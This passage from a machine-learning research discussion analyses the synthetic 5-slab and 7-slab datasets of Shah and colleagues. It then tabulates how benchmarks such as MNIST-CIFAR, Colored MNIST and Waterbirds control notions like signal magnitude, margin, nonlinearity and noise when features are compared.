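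Comparing 5-slabs with 7-slabs removes most of this problem, since both have an average squared value of about 0.20. Shah and colleagues also put fewer examples in the outer intervals, so that x² has the same average in both classes. This removes the second-order signal calculated earlier for equally full intervals. The lowest-order signal left is in x⁴, whose average differs between the classes by 0.11 for a 5-slab and 0.03 for a 7-slab. So the preference for 5-slabs is the clearest evidence in these datasets for an effect of nonlinearity.

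In the table, "fixed" means the two features are equal or nearly equal on that notion, and "favours" marks the feature that the notion makes easier. "Unknown" means the design doesn't control the notion and it's unclear which feature the notion makes easier.

| Notion | MNIST-CIFAR | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | Linear and 5-slab | 5-slab and 7-slab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal magnitude | Area fixed, contrast not | Favours colour | Favours background | Favours linear | Fixed |
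| Input-space margin | Unknown | Not defined | Unknown | Minimum fixed, average favours linear | Minimum fixed, average slightly favours 5-slab |
| Input dimension | Favours digit | Favours colour | Unknown | Fixed at one | Fixed at one |
| Nonlinearity | Favours digit | Favours colour | Unknown | Favours linear | Favours 5-slab |
| Noise | Errors fixed at zero, spread favours digit | Errors favour colour | Errors favour bird, spread unknown | Errors fixed at zero, spread favours linear | Fixed |
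| Decodability before training | Probably favours digit | Probably favours colour | Unknown, depends on pretraining | Probably favours linear | Probably favours 5-slab |
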